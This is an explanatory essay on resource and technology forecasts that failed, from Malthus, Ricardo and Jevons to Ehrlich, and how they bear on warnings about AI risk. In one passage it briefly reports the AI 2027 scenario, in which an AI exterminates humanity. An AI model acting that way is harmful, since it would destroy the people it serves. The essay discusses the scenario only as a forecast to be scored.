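# Technological and resource fears that did not materialise, and what they teach about AI risk forecasts

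## What counts as a fear that did not materialise?

Since the end of the eighteenth century, economists, engineers and scientists have published forecasts that food, coal, fertiliser, oil or metals would run out, or that some new machine would bring disaster. Many of those disasters never came. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon left the AI company Anthropic and publicly warned that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Commentators answered such warnings by pointing to this record, citing Thomas Malthus, who wrote about food and population in 1798, and Paul Ehrlich, the American biologist who in 1968 forecast mass famine for the 1970s.

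*The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (Issues & Insights editorial board, 2026) prints Coxon's words next to a 1970 line in which Ehrlich expected 100 to 200 million people a year to starve over the following decade. *The Doom Franchise* (Recht, 2026), notes for a graduate seminar on forecasting, places AI scenarios in the same lineage as Ehrlich and *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book that based its warnings on a computer simulation. Whether the comparison is a good reply depends on what happened in each of the older cases, and "it didn't happen" can describe several quite different outcomes.

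### Shortages and hazards

A scarcity forecast is a prediction that demand will outrun the supply of a resource because technology improves too slowly. For example, Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) recounts how intellectuals discussing Britain's "coal question" in the 1860s worried that the coal would eventually run out and that industrial civilisation would end as a result. A hazard forecast is a prediction that a technology will itself cause great harm. Warnings about nuclear war and AI are hazard forecasts.

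People who forecast a shortage assume that invention will be too slow to prevent it, so rapid invention proves them wrong. But rapid invention may bring a forecast hazard closer, because people who forecast hazards usually assume that the technology will work, perhaps very well. A long list of failed shortage forecasts is therefore mostly evidence that people underrate invention, which makes it an awkward argument against a warning that AI will become extremely capable. Lists of failed doomsday predictions tend to mix the two kinds. The list in Palladium includes nuclear war, resource depletion, overpopulation and AI, though the article acknowledges that each prediction has its own reasoning and deserves its own assessment.

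### What a forecast has to state

Nobody can mark a forecast right or wrong unless it includes a quantity, a date and the conditions under which it holds.

Ehrlich's forecast meets this standard fairly well. In the 1968 prologue, reprinted in Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* (2026), he gave a quantity (hundreds of millions of people starving to death) and a date (the 1970s). He also said no conditions applied, since the deaths would come "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". He added that it was too late to prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate. By 2023 that rate had fallen by a third, from 12 deaths a year per 1,000 people when he wrote to 8. A scorer still has to check which version of the text is being quoted, because the Los Angeles Times' *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything* (2026) has the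 famines coming in "the 1970s and 1980s", apparently the wording of a later edition, which doubles the window.

When people retell a forecast, they most often leave out its conditions. The board at Issues & Insights also quotes President Jimmy Carter, who said in 1977 that the world could use up all its proven oil reserves by the end of the next decade if consumption kept rising by 5 per cent a year, as it had in the past. World consumption fell in the early 1980s, so his forecast was never tested.

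Forecast dates can also make it hard to judge whether a fear has failed to materialise. *AI 2027* is a scenario published in April 2025 by a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, and in one of its two endings an AI exterminates humanity. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, notes that 2027 was the group's "modal (most likely) year" at publication, while its medians were somewhat later. The median is the year by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened, and it can fall well after the mode if the remaining probability is spread over many later years. The title's year also refers to the arrival of very powerful AI, and the scenario places the extermination in mid-2030. Humanity's survival to 1 January 2028 would therefore settle less than the title suggests.

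Some forecasts are stated as probabilities. Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, put the chance that AI could kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026). Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, complains that people who say this can't lose, because if the decade passes quietly they will claim to have been 90 per cent right. He contrasts them with the political scientist Hans Morgenthau, who declared in 1979 that the world was moving towards a nuclear war that nothing could prevent, and who lost credibility as the years passed without one.

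Mueller has a point, and a simple calculation shows how big it is. Suppose a reader thinks the true risk over a decade is equally likely to be 10 per cent or 1 per cent, and everyone survives the decade. Survival had a 90 per cent chance if the risk was 10 per cent and a 99 per cent chance if it was 1 per cent, so the reader should now favour the lower figure, but only by about 52 to 48.

This isn't necessarily a trick on the forecaster's part. A weather forecaster also says "10 per cent", and people can check her forecasts by collecting hundreds of such days and counting how many were wet, but nobody can do the same with decades in which humanity might have gone extinct. Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND, quoted in the Los Angeles Times, calls such predictions "prophecies" because each depends on untestable assumptions about how events would lead to extinction. People can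 score only the nearer-term claims in good time, such as what AI systems will be able to do by a given year.

### Growth at a constant rate

A great many of these forecasts depend on extrapolation, which means extending a past trend into the future at the same rate. When a quantity grows by a fixed percentage each year, the yearly increase gets larger, because it is a percentage of a larger total. The doubling time is how long the quantity takes to double, and it is roughly 70 divided by the yearly percentage. (The 70 comes from the natural logarithm of 2, which is 0.693, multiplied by a hundred and rounded to something easy to divide.) At 3.5 per cent a year the doubling time is about 20 years:

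| Years from the start | Multiple of the starting amount |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 2.0 |
| 40 | 4.0 |
| 60 | 7.9 |
| 80 | 15.7 |
| 100 | 31.2 |

At 3.5 per cent annual growth, a quantity multiplies about 31 times in a century, and about half of that growth falls in the last twenty years. This is why fixed stocks cause alarm. If miners dig 3.5 per cent more ore each year and take eighty years to remove half of a deposit, they will exhaust the rest in about twenty more, and the deposit will have looked ample for most of that time. The multiple is also very sensitive to the growth rate, falling to about 12 at 2.5 per cent.

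The arithmetic in these forecasts is rarely wrong, but the assumption that the rate will hold is doubtful, because a rate holds only while something sustains it. Recht argues that exponential progress in engineering requires an exponentially growing supply of resources, which someone has to provide.

The most extravagant example comes from Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-American scientist. In 1960 he and his colleagues fitted a curve to two thousand years of population figures and published it in *Science*. Their curve was steeper than the one in the table because the percentage growth rate itself rose with the population. Each doubling took about half as long as the one before, so the curve reached infinity on a definite date. They gave the date as Friday 13 November 2026 and wrote that people would not starve but would be "squeezed to death". The date was partly a joke, since 13 November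 was von Foerster's birthday.

Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) reports a review by the economist Javier Birchenall, who found that von Foerster's curve at first beat the conventional demographic projections of the 1960s and 1970s, which were repeatedly too low. Then population growth slowed and the curve failed. Birchenall argues that von Foerster mistook the demographic conditions of his own time for permanent ones. He adds that an observer in 200 BCE who extended the trends of the Neolithic would have made the same mistake and expected today's population by about the year 1000. A trend can therefore fit for decades and outperform expert projections, yet give little indication of when it will stop.

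### Five verdicts

A forecast of a disaster that has not happened can get one of five verdicts, whether or not the predicted date has passed.

1. False alarm: the harm would not have occurred even if nobody had acted. Ehrlich said in 1971 that he would take even money that England would not exist in 2000, and nobody had to rescue England.
2. Averted case: the harm did not occur because people acted on the warning, as they did when they cut the pollution that was destroying the ozone layer.
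3. Right mechanism, wrong date or size: British coal output did peak and dwindle, but half a century after the warnings of the 1860s, and industrial civilisation carried on.
4. Condition never met: Carter's oil warning assumed a growth in consumption that stopped.
5. Not yet decided: Coxon's "end of the decade" has not arrived.

The third verdict is easy to abuse, because almost any failed forecaster can say he was merely early. When Ehrlich died in March 2026, the sub-headline of his *New York Times* obituary called his predictions "premature", and a columnist in the *Los Angeles Times* demanded to know which ones. The objection seems fair, because "premature" implies that the process is under way but slower than predicted, whereas the share of undernourished people in developing countries fell from 37 per cent around 1970 to 8.2 per cent in 2024, according to figures in *Reason*. A forecaster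 should get the third verdict only if the thing he described has been moving in the direction he predicted. "Not yet decided" has a similar weakness, since a forecast without a date can keep that verdict for ever.

### Predictions that change the outcome

A prediction can fail because people react to it, so false alarms are much harder to tell from averted cases than the list suggests. The American sociologist Robert K. Merton described this effect, now called the self-defeating prophecy, in a 1936 paper on the unanticipated consequences of deliberate action. Econlib's *Unintended Consequences* gives the example of the twentieth century's famine warnings, which helped to spur the crop research that then made the famines unlikely.

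*The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) illustrates the opposite case with an imaginary bank. In 1932 the Last National Bank is sound. A rumour spreads that it is insolvent, depositors queue to withdraw their money, and by the end of the week the bank has failed, making the rumour true. Merton remarks that predictions about people become part of the situation they respond to, whereas predictions about Halley's comet do not alter its orbit. In a footnote he names the counterpart, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes behaviour so much that it fails to come true, but he does not discuss it further.

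When a predicted harm does not arrive, there may never have been any danger, or the warning may have prevented it, and the two cases can look the same in hindsight. Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they're wrong* (2026), a report on a conference held in Vienna to mark von Foerster's doomsday date, mentions the mathematical models behind the pandemic lockdowns. The lockdowns helped to keep the models' worst figures from coming true. Someone who compared only the worst figure with the final death toll would conclude that the modellers had been wrong.

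A forecaster who was simply mistaken can also claim that action averted the harm. Calling a case averted therefore requires evidence that people acted in time and on a scale that could have mattered, and ideally that things went worse where nobody acted. Ehrlich can't use this defence for his forecast, whatever good his warning may have done, because he had said that no crash programme would help.

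A warning can also make the harm more likely. The Hindustan Times reports a fear that frightening predictions from AI companies work as advertising, since a technology that could cripple a country sounds like one worth investing in. Recht says scenarios such as *AI 2027* are "design documents, not forecasts", taken from the plans of companies with trillions of dollars to spend. If he is right, some of the scenarios' correct predictions will show only that the companies carried out their plans.

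Even after decades, the fact that no nuclear war has taken place is compatible with three verdicts on the fear of one. Mueller puts Morgenthau's prediction in a list of alarms that came to nothing. A *New York Times* editorial of September 2026 took the same peaceful decades as proof that society can restrain a dangerous innovation "once it decides to", which makes nuclear war an averted danger. Mueller quotes that line with approval, although it fits poorly with his list. *The sirens of the AI apocalypse*, in Prospect, replies that the claim depends mostly on "once it decides to", because people first have to recognise the danger as real. The fear could also be classed as not yet decided, since the weapons still exist.

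### From single cases to a record

The claim that such warnings usually fail is about many cases, and we need three more terms to examine it.

A reference class is the set of past cases to which someone compares a new case. A warning about AI could be compared with predictions of the end of the world, forecasts of shortage, or engineers' warnings about their own products, and the choice strongly affects how likely the AI warning seems to be right.

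The base rate is how often an outcome occurred within a reference class. If harm occurred in 3 of 60 cases, the base rate of harm is 5 per cent. But if another 12 cases would have led to harm had people not acted, the danger was real in 15 of the 60, or 25 per cent.

A selection effect is a distortion that arises when people are more likely to record, remember or observe some cases than others. Editors reprint the most extravagant failed forecasts, and if a forecast of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to record it.

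## What did Malthus and Ricardo predict, and what happened to crop yields?

Thomas Robert Malthus, an English clergyman, published *An Essay on the Principle of Population* in 1798 as a reply to William Godwin in England and the Marquis de Condorcet in France, who believed that reason and better institutions could end poverty. Malthus thought population growth would always prevent this. In 1815 his friend David Ricardo, a stockbroker turned economist, made the related argument that a growing country would have to farm worse and worse land, and that the cost of doing so might eventually stop its growth. Most later scarcity forecasts resemble one of these two arguments.

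### An island of seven million

Malthus took the growth of the United States population as the rate at which people multiply when nothing stops them. Land there was plentiful and people married young, and the population had doubled in about 25 years, growing by roughly 2.8 per cent a year. He thought food could grow only by a fixed amount in each period, because farmers can't keep doubling the harvest from the same fields. He then applied both rates to Great Britain, which he believed had seven million people and enough food for all of them.

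| Years from the start | Population if nothing checks it (millions) | People the food could support (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 25 | 14 | 14 |
| 50 | 28 | 21 |
| 75 | 56 | 28 |
| 100 | 112 | 35 |

In Malthus's calculation, 77 million people would have nothing to eat after a century. He considered his figures for food generous because they assumed British farmers would double their output in the first 25 years.

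Malthus didn't expect Britain to have 112 million people in the 1890s, although people often read the last row as a forecast. People can't survive without food, so something must hold the population down throughout. He called these forces checks. Positive checks, such as famine, disease or war, raise the number of deaths, and preventive checks, such as late marriage, lower the number of births. In 1798 he argued that every check amounted to either misery or vice. Condorcet had conceded that population might outgrow the food supply in some remote age. Malthus replied that population was already pressing against the food supply and had done so at every stage of history.

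So the theory contains no date and no collapse. Moynihan writes in *The Classification of Humankind, and the Birth of Population Science* that Malthus is "often railed against, rarely actually read", and explains that Malthus had in mind a continual paring back of the population. Extinction didn't worry Malthus, because he was sure that people would multiply again.

Malthus's theory is difficult to test because he gave no date, but he did make a conditional prediction. He predicted that whenever ordinary people get more food, they will raise more children, until the larger population has used up the extra food. He would be wrong if people became much better fed and then had fewer children.

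In the second edition of *An Essay on the Principle of Population*, published in 1803, Malthus gave up part of his original argument by admitting a check on population that was neither vice nor misery. He called it "moral restraint", meaning putting off marriage until one could afford a family and remaining chaste until then. He wrote in the preface that he had tried to soften some of the first edition's harshest conclusions.

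This was a large concession. In 1798 Malthus had argued that mass poverty was unavoidable, but from 1803 he held that it depended on how people behaved, and that a nation that married late could in principle live comfortably. The change also made his theory harder to refute, because he could now credit restraint if a country's population grew slowly and its people ate well. He also raised his starting figure for Britain's population to eleven million, because the country's first census, in 1801, had found far more people than he had supposed.

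### Corn, rent and profit in 1815

The long war with France, especially in its later years, made foreign grain harder to import. Prices rose, and farmers ploughed land that had not been worth farming before. Peace brought cheap grain back, landowners demanded protection, and in March 1815 Parliament passed a Corn Law that kept foreign wheat out until the home price reached 80 shillings a quarter (eight bushels, or a little under 220 kilograms of wheat). West, Malthus and Ricardo all published pamphlets during the debate. De Vivo (2015), in *David Ricardo's An Essay on the Effects of a Low Price*, considers that Ricardo's pamphlet put the case for free trade on a firmer and more original footing than either side had managed until then.

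All three men relied on diminishing returns, the principle that each added unit of labour or capital on the same land yields less than the one before. Edward West, an Oxford fellow, gave the simplest example in his anonymously published *Essay on the Application of Capital to Land*. Suppose £100 spent on a piece of land brings back £120, a profit of 20 per cent. West reckoned that £200 spent on the same land would bring back perhaps £230, not £240. The second £100 would earn only £10, and the average profit would fall to 15 per cent.

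His proof that the return on good land falls as more labourers work it needs no data. If the return did not fall, nobody would farm poor land, but people do.

This shows that returns diminish as long as farmers use the same methods. West saw that whether better methods might outpace the decline was a separate question. He allowed that machinery and the division of labour could in theory make farm work steadily more productive, but argued that the country's wealth would then grow at an ever faster rate and profits would keep rising. He thought this was plainly contrary to fact, because everyone agreed that profits were lower in rich countries than in poor ones. Over the next hundred years, though, British output grew much faster than in the previous hundred, so the consequence he had rejected turned out to be partly true.

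Ricardo used diminishing returns to explain how income is divided. In his example, a farmer in a new country invests capital worth 200 quarters of wheat in the best land and makes a profit of 100 quarters, or 50 per cent. Once the best land is taken, the next farmer has to go further away or use poorer soil. He needs capital worth 210 quarters to raise the same crop, so his profit is only 90 quarters, or 43 per cent.

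Competition then does the rest. Nobody will settle for 43 per cent on the new land while the old land pays 50, so farmers bid against each other for the old land until it also leaves them 43 per cent. That is 86 of its 100 quarters. The landlord collects the other 14 as rent, although he has done nothing new. Ricardo, in *An Essay on Profits*, repeated the step for eight pieces of land, each needing 10 quarters more capital than the last:

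| Pieces of land in use | Rate of profit | Total profits (quarters) | Total rent (quarters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100 | 0 |
| 2 | 43% | 176 | 14 |
| 3 | 36% | 228 | 42 |
| 4 | 30% | 259 | 81 |
| 5 | 25% | 275 | 125 |
| 6 | 20% | 270 | 180 |
| 7 | 15% | 241.5 | 248.5 |
| 8 | 11% | 205.5 | 314.5 |

Farmers as a group earn the most when they farm five pieces of land. After that they invest more and earn less in total, and by the seventh piece the landlords take more than half of the net produce. The profits of merchants and manufacturers fall too, because capital moves out of farming whenever trade pays better, which evens out the rate of profit everywhere. Ricardo concluded that the landlord's interest was always opposed to that of every other class.

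The stationary economy follows from the falling rate of profit. People invest in the hope of profit and largely out of past profits, so when the rate gets low enough they stop adding capital. Employers then have no reason to hire more workers, wages stay near what a family needs to live on, and the population stops growing. Ricardo developed the idea at greater length in *On The Principles of Political Economy* (1817), where he credited Malthus and West with the doctrine of rent.

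Ricardo stated the conditions for his prediction clearly. In his table he assumed that "no improvements take place in agriculture", and he listed better farming, cheap imported corn and a fall in wages as the three things that would raise profits again. He also wrote that Britain was still "at a great distance from the end of our resources". His prediction was for a country that shut out foreign grain and learned nothing new about farming, and he wanted Parliament to stop shutting out the grain.

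Malthus supported the import restrictions. France had recently banned grain exports whenever its own price rose above about 49 shillings, and in *The Grounds of an Opinion* he feared that if Britain depended on French wheat, it would lose that supply in the years when British grain was short. Although he is often remembered as a pessimist about food, he believed Britain could feed itself because he had become hopeful about its soil. If farmers drained and limed the heavy clay lands, he thought, two horses and one man could work fields that then took three or four horses, a man and a boy. He expected that farmers could feed "a very great increase of population" if the best existing methods spread across the country.

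Ricardo answered that an embargo would ruin foreign farmers who had planted for the English market, so their governments would hardly dare to impose one. He pointed out that even Napoleon had licensed grain exports to England when English prices were high.

### Population and wheat yields after 1800

The census counted 10.5 million people in Great Britain in 1801, 20.8 million in 1851 and 37 million in 1901. The population took about fifty years to double, twice as long as in Malthus's example, and then grew slightly more slowly.

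Wheat yields rose much less than the population. By 1800 English farmers were getting about 1.5 tonnes a hectare (about 22 bushels an acre), according to HumanProgress, a website that promotes an optimistic view of economic growth. James Caird, who toured the English counties for *The Times* in 1850 and 1851, put the average at between 26 and 27 bushels, and the official returns for the end of the century give around 30. On these figures, an acre of wheat produced roughly a third more in 1901 than in 1801, while the population had multiplied by three and a half.

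Yield figures from before the 1880s are estimates, and historians disagree about them. Our World in Data (2025) puts English cereal yields at about 0.6 tonnes a hectare for centuries before they began to climb, whereas HumanProgress puts wheat yields at just over a tonne as early as the sixteenth century. Some of the gap may arise because one figure covers all cereals and the other only wheat. The later rise looks sudden when compared with the lower figure, but like a continuation of slow growth when compared with the higher one.

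Weather also distorts estimates of yield growth. *Weather shocks and English wheat yields, 1690-1871* reports that unusually bad weather lowered yields in the 1690s and unusually good weather raised them in the late 1850s. Comparing the two periods therefore makes farming seem to have improved more than it did. The paper estimates that earlier researchers overstated the underlying growth by perhaps 50 per cent, so an apparent gain of nine bushels would really be a gain of six.

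Even the size of the national harvest is uncertain. Brunt explains in *Estimating English Wheat Production in the Industrial Revolution* that most researchers have inferred it from demand, by working out how much wheat people would have bought. He instead estimated it directly from a model of yields that took account of weather and technology. Inferring the harvest from demand is a risky way to test Malthus, because it assumes a good deal about how much people were eating, which is what is in dispute.

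Estimates of food per person reflect this uncertainty. Harris et al. (2015) compared two sets. In the first, which uses crop figures that the historian B. A. Holderness took from investigators of the time, calories per head rise through the eighteenth century and then hardly change between 1800 and 1850. In the second, which uses crop figures from Turner, Beckett and Afton, they rise much more before 1750, then fall slightly, then rise again. Food per person doesn't collapse in either set while the population doubles, but in the first, agricultural improvement between 1800 and 1850 only just kept up with population growth.

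Yields improved slowly for a long time after that. Our World in Data's *Crop Yields* (2017) puts British cereal yields at 2 to 2.5 tonnes a hectare in the 1940s. They then doubled or tripled between the 1950s and the 1990s, after chemists had learned to make nitrogen fertiliser from the air.

### How Britain fed 37 million people

Until about the middle of the nineteenth century British farmers grew most of the country's food, with some grain coming from Ireland. They enclosed and ploughed more land and farmed it better. In the Norfolk rotation a field grew wheat, turnips, barley and clover in successive years. The clover added nitrogen to the soil, the turnips fed animals through the winter, and the animals produced manure, so farmers no longer had to leave a field empty to recover. Brunt (2004), in *Nature or Nurture*, measured the effect of different techniques on wheat yields around 1770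 and found that drainage was one of the traditional methods that raised them. In the 1840s manufacturers began making cheap clay pipes, which allowed landowners to drain the heavy soils that Malthus had written about.

Two new fertilisers arrived in the same decade. Merchants shipped guano, the dried droppings of seabirds, from islands off Peru, and in 1842 John Bennet Lawes patented a process for treating bones or phosphate rock with sulphuric acid to make superphosphate, which plants can absorb quickly. Both raised yields, but the modest rise from 22 bushels to 30 was the combined effect of these fertilisers, the drains and the rotations. Part of that rise also depended on guano, which was imported and in limited supply.

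Imported grain did far more. Parliament repealed the Corn Laws in 1846, and the duties fell to almost nothing by 1849. The effect was moderate at first but became enormous in the 1870s, when railways reached the American prairies and steamships made the Atlantic crossing cheap. By 1901 Britain was importing around three-quarters of its wheat. British-grown wheat therefore supplied bread for about nine million people, fewer than had lived in the country a century earlier. Farmers could have grown more wheat, but many had switched to meat and milk because grain was no longer profitable.

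This makes the usual account, that British farmers proved Malthus wrong, rather misleading. Their harvests fell far short of his arithmetical ratio, which had granted them a fivefold increase in food for the sake of argument. Britain imported grain from Kansas and Ukraine and paid for it by exporting coal, cloth and machinery.

The cheap grain also proved Ricardo's forecast wrong. The price of wheat fell from more than 50 shillings a quarter in the early 1870s to less than 23 in 1894, and farm rents fell instead of rising. Profits had risen even before the imports arrived. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated in 2009 that the rate of profit roughly doubled during the industrial revolution, while labour and land both lost part of their share of national income. Ricardo was wrong about Britain, but his forecast of a stationary economy was conditional, and its conditions never held.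 Both of the remedies he had named arrived, and the campaigners who got the Corn Laws repealed had borrowed some of their arguments from him.

The danger Malthus had warned of in 1815 was also real. In 1917 German submarines sank grain ships faster than Britain could replace them, and for some months the government feared that food would run short. Convoys and rationing got the country through.

Finally, the birth rate fell. England and Wales had about 36 births a year per 1,000 people in the mid-1870s, and between 28 and 29 by 1901. Couples who married in the 1860s had about six children on average, while those who married in the 1900s had little more than three. This fall explains why the pressure on food never returned, though it came too late to explain why Britain hadn't starved in 1850.

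Demographers call this sequence the demographic transition. Deaths fall first, while births stay high, so the population grows very fast for a few generations. Then births fall too, and growth slows. ACOUP's *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025), an essay by a historian of Rome, argues that Malthus was writing near the beginning of this process in Britain and mistook an unusual burst of growth for a permanent law. No society has gone through the transition more than once. Paul Ehrlich and other writers in the 1960s repeated the mistake when they assumed that poorer countries would not go through the same transition as Europe.

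Malthus's conditional prediction failed from the 1870s, when British families had more to eat but chose to have fewer children. His idea of "moral restraint" doesn't explain this, because births fell mostly within marriage, through contraception and abstinence, and he regarded contraception as a vice.

### The case for Malthus before 1800

Some economic historians think Malthus described nearly all of history up to his own lifetime well. Gregory Clark, the best known of them, argued in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007) that the average person in 1800 was no better off than the average person of the Stone Age. In his account, inventions had increased the population without making people richer. On this view, Malthus correctly explained how economies had worked, but he did so just as that pattern was ending.

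The Black Death, the favourite example, killed perhaps a third to a half of the English population in the mid-fourteenth century. The survivors had more land each, and wages rose. Harris et al. (2014) cite estimates by Stephen Broadberry and his colleagues that consumption peaked at 2,467 calories per person per day in the 1380s. People in England did not eat as well again until the 1860s, so there was no lasting gain in food per head for nearly five centuries, as Malthus would have expected.

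Broadberry and his colleagues, who are among Clark's main critics, estimate that English income per head was rising slowly for centuries before the industrial revolution. ACOUP explains how both findings can be true. When farmers grow more food, some of the extra people can make pots, tools and houses instead of farming. A family may then eat the same 3,000 calories as its ancestors but have a tiled roof and clean water. Measured by food alone, the two families would seem equally poor. Malthus may therefore have been roughly right about diets before 1800 but too pessimistic about living standards.

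ACOUP also objects to the timescale. Exponential population growth will always overtake linear growth in food production eventually, but before modern times populations grew so slowly that this could take many centuries. A plague, an invasion or a new technique usually came first. Even the Black Death doesn't fit the theory well, because the plague arrived along trade routes and would probably have been about as deadly if Europe had had 10 or 15 per cent fewer people.

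The evidence is too thin to settle the argument. Allen's estimate of calories per head around 1750 is nearly two-thirds higher than Broadberry's, and that gap is larger than most of the long-run changes either side is trying to explain.

### The Irish famine

The century went very differently in Ireland, which was then part of the United Kingdom. The 1841 census counted 8.2 million people there, about three million of whom lived almost entirely on potatoes. A blight ruined a large part of the potato crop in 1845 and most of it in 1846. About a million people died over the next few years, and at least another million left. By 1851 the population had fallen to 6.6 million.

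The Irish famine looks like a textbook example of Malthus's "positive check". The population had grown fast, families had divided their land into tiny plots, and they relied on the potato because no other crop would feed so many people from so little ground. In 1815 Malthus had described Ireland as a country with too little capital and too many people. Two years later he wrote to Ricardo that much of its population should be "swept from the soil into large manufacturing and commercial Towns". Writers hostile to him often end the quotation at "soil", which makes his recommendation of factory jobs sound much more sinister.

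The economic historian Joel Mokyr made the strongest challenge to this reading in *Why Ireland Starved* (1983). If overpopulation made Ireland poor, its most crowded counties should have been the poorest, after allowing for other differences. Mokyr compared all 32 counties and found little sign of this. He put more weight on the lack of capital, the other cause Malthus had named.

The blight was a plant disease that came from the Americas, and the size of Ireland's population did not cause it. It also struck Belgium and the Netherlands, where far fewer people died. Government decisions also greatly affected how many people died. In the summer of 1847 public soup kitchens were feeding about three million people a day, so the state was able to provide relief on that scale. The government then closed them and left local Irish taxpayers, many of whom were themselves ruined, to pay for relief.

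Poverty and dependence on a single crop explain why the blight killed so many, and rapid population growth had probably made that dependence worse, which is consistent with Malthus's theory. The aftermath is harder to reconcile with it. The survivors had more land each, and their wages and diets improved, so according to Malthus they should have married earlier and the population should have recovered. Instead, they married later or emigrated, and by 1901 Ireland had only 4.5 million people.

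## Why did Britain's coal and the world's nitrogen not run out on schedule?

Victorian Britain paid for its imported grain with coal, and with goods that depended on cheap coal. In *The Coal Question* (1865), William Stanley Jevons asked how long the coal would stay cheap. A generation later, the chemist William Crookes made a similar calculation for wheat and the nitrogen fertiliser it needs. Neither shortage came when their figures implied it would, and the reasons differed.

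### A hundred years at 3.5 per cent

Nobody knew how much coal Britain mined until 1854, when the Mining Record Office began collecting returns from the collieries. The first total was about 65 million tons, roughly twice what some leading statisticians had guessed. Jevons rejected the older guesses and calculated growth from the first ten years of returns. He got 3.26 per cent a year, or 3.7 per cent if he compared only the boom years of 1854 and 1861, and settled on 3.5 per cent.

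Jevons projected that Britain's annual coal consumption would grow from 83.6 million tons in 1861 to 2,607.5 million tons in 1961. Total consumption from 1861 to 1970 would be about 103 billion tons. The geologist Edward Hull had estimated that Britain had 83 billion tons within 4,000 feet of the surface, when the deepest mine went down about 2,500 feet. At the projected rate of growth, Britain would use up all of that coal in a little more than a century.

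Finding more coal would hardly have helped. Jevons thought that half as much coal again would delay the peak by perhaps one generation, and even this was an overestimate. If consumption grew by 3.5 per cent a year, 83 billion tons would last about 104 years and 124.5 billion tons about 115.

Jevons forecast that growth would noticeably slow within a century, and that coal would become expensive enough to damage British industry "perhaps within a lifetime". He didn't expect consumption to follow the curve in the graph opposite his title page. His caption, reproduced by the Victorian Web, describes the curve as "showing the impossibility of a long continuance of that progress". His reasoning is close to Ricardo's, with deeper seams in place of worse land. Miners take the easy coal first, and Jevons reckoned that fuel would cost twice as much once the average depth reached 2,000 feet.

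In the preface to the second edition of his book, Jevons called the mines "literally inexhaustible", because people would stop digging when the coal got too expensive. Palladium says intellectuals of the time feared that industrial civilisation would end with the coal, but that fear isn't in the book. Jevons also complained about his readers, including a newspaper correspondent who had claimed that on Jevons's assumptions Britain would have 576 million inhabitants in 1961.

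### Why better engines didn't reassure him

Many critics replied that engineers would learn to burn less coal. Jevons thought this would make matters worse. Suppose an ironmaster finds a way to smelt a ton of iron with less coal. His profits rise, other people build furnaces, the price of iron falls and customers buy more of it. If sales grow enough, the furnaces together burn more coal than before. Scottish ironmasters had cut the coal they used per ton of iron to less than a third of its earlier level, but their total consumption had gone up tenfold, so they must have been making more than thirty times as much iron.

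The steam engine had a similar history. Jevons wrote that Thomas Savery's early engine "consumed no coal, because its rate of consumption was too high", meaning that it burned so much coal that nobody could afford to run it. By 1859, engines did about ten times as much work per bushel of coal as those of 1769, and this efficiency made them widespread.

Economists now call this the rebound effect. A more efficient machine makes each unit of work cheaper, so people use it to do more work, and part of the expected saving disappears. If fuel use rises, they call it the Jevons paradox. When an engine becomes twice as efficient, this happens only if its owners want more than twice as much work from it. If they want 50 per cent more work, they burn three-quarters of the fuel they did before, and half of the expected saving is lost. If they want three times as much, they burn 50 per cent more fuel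 than before.

Jevons's claim that greater efficiency would increase coal use was plausible for steam power in 1865, when steam ploughs and long-distance steamships needed only a cheaper engine to become practical. It's less plausible for heating a house, because a family wants only so much warmth. Jevons himself made an exception for domestic fires, which burned about a third of the coal, and thought that savings there would last. His Scottish figures are also weaker evidence than he supposed, since railway companies were buying huge amounts of iron in those years and would have bought much of it anyway.

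### The substitutes he rejected

Jevons devoted a chapter to possible replacements for coal. He considered wind too irregular and weak. The Dowlais ironworks in Wales, whose engines produced 7,308 horsepower, would have needed a thousand large windmills. Firewood equal to Britain's yearly coal would have taken forests two and a half times the area of the country. When a correspondent to *The Times* proposed using windmills to generate electricity and split water into hydrogen fuel, Jevons answered that hydrogen was too bulky and leaked too easily. He also correctly pointed out that electricity only carries energy from another source.

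He conceded that petroleum was better than coal for many purposes, but it cost £15 a ton, and he thought the natural supply was "far more limited and uncertain than that of coal". He also believed that the earth's heat had distilled petroleum from coal, so once the wells failed, manufacturers would have to distil it from coal themselves. Burning oil would then use up coal faster.

Jevons relied more on two general arguments than on the details. First, engineers had already brought windmills and water wheels close to their theoretical limits, while the steam engine could still become about three times as efficient, so progress would increase coal's advantage. Second, any new source of power would also be open to other countries. He accepted that somebody might one day collect the energy of sunbeams, or discover a source "now unknown", but he thought this would end Britain's special position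 as surely as expensive coal would.

### What happened to the coal

FRED's *Coal Production for United Kingdom*, a table in an American economic database, gives the output year by year:

| Year | Jevons's extrapolation (million tons) | Actual output in FRED (million tons) |
|---|---|---|
| 1871 | 117.9 | 117.4 |
| 1881 | 166.3 | 154.2 |
| 1891 | 234.7 | 185.5 |
| 1901 | 331.0 | 219.0 |
| 1911 | 466.9 | 271.9 |
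| 1921 | 658.6 | 163.3 |

The extrapolation was almost exact for ten years, then exceeded actual output by more and more. Output grew by only about 2 per cent a year between 1871 and 1911 and peaked at 287.4 million tons in 1913. (The 1921 figure is unusually low because the owners locked the miners out for three months in a dispute over pay.) The extrapolation gives 2,607 million tons for 1961, but British miners produced fewer than 200 million that year.

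From 1861 to 1913 British miners dug up about 9 billion tons, roughly a ninth of Hull's estimate, so the coal was nowhere near gone when output started to fall. Output fell because demand did. About a third of the coal mined in 1913 was exported or used to fuel ships, and after the First World War foreign customers bought less of it while shipowners changed to oil. Railways, households and power stations gave up coal later. The UK government's *Solid Fuels and Derived Gases* (2026) reports that the last coal-fired power station closed in September 2024 and that the country mined 120,000 tonnes in 2025. It estimates that about 3.8 billion tonnes are still worth mining.

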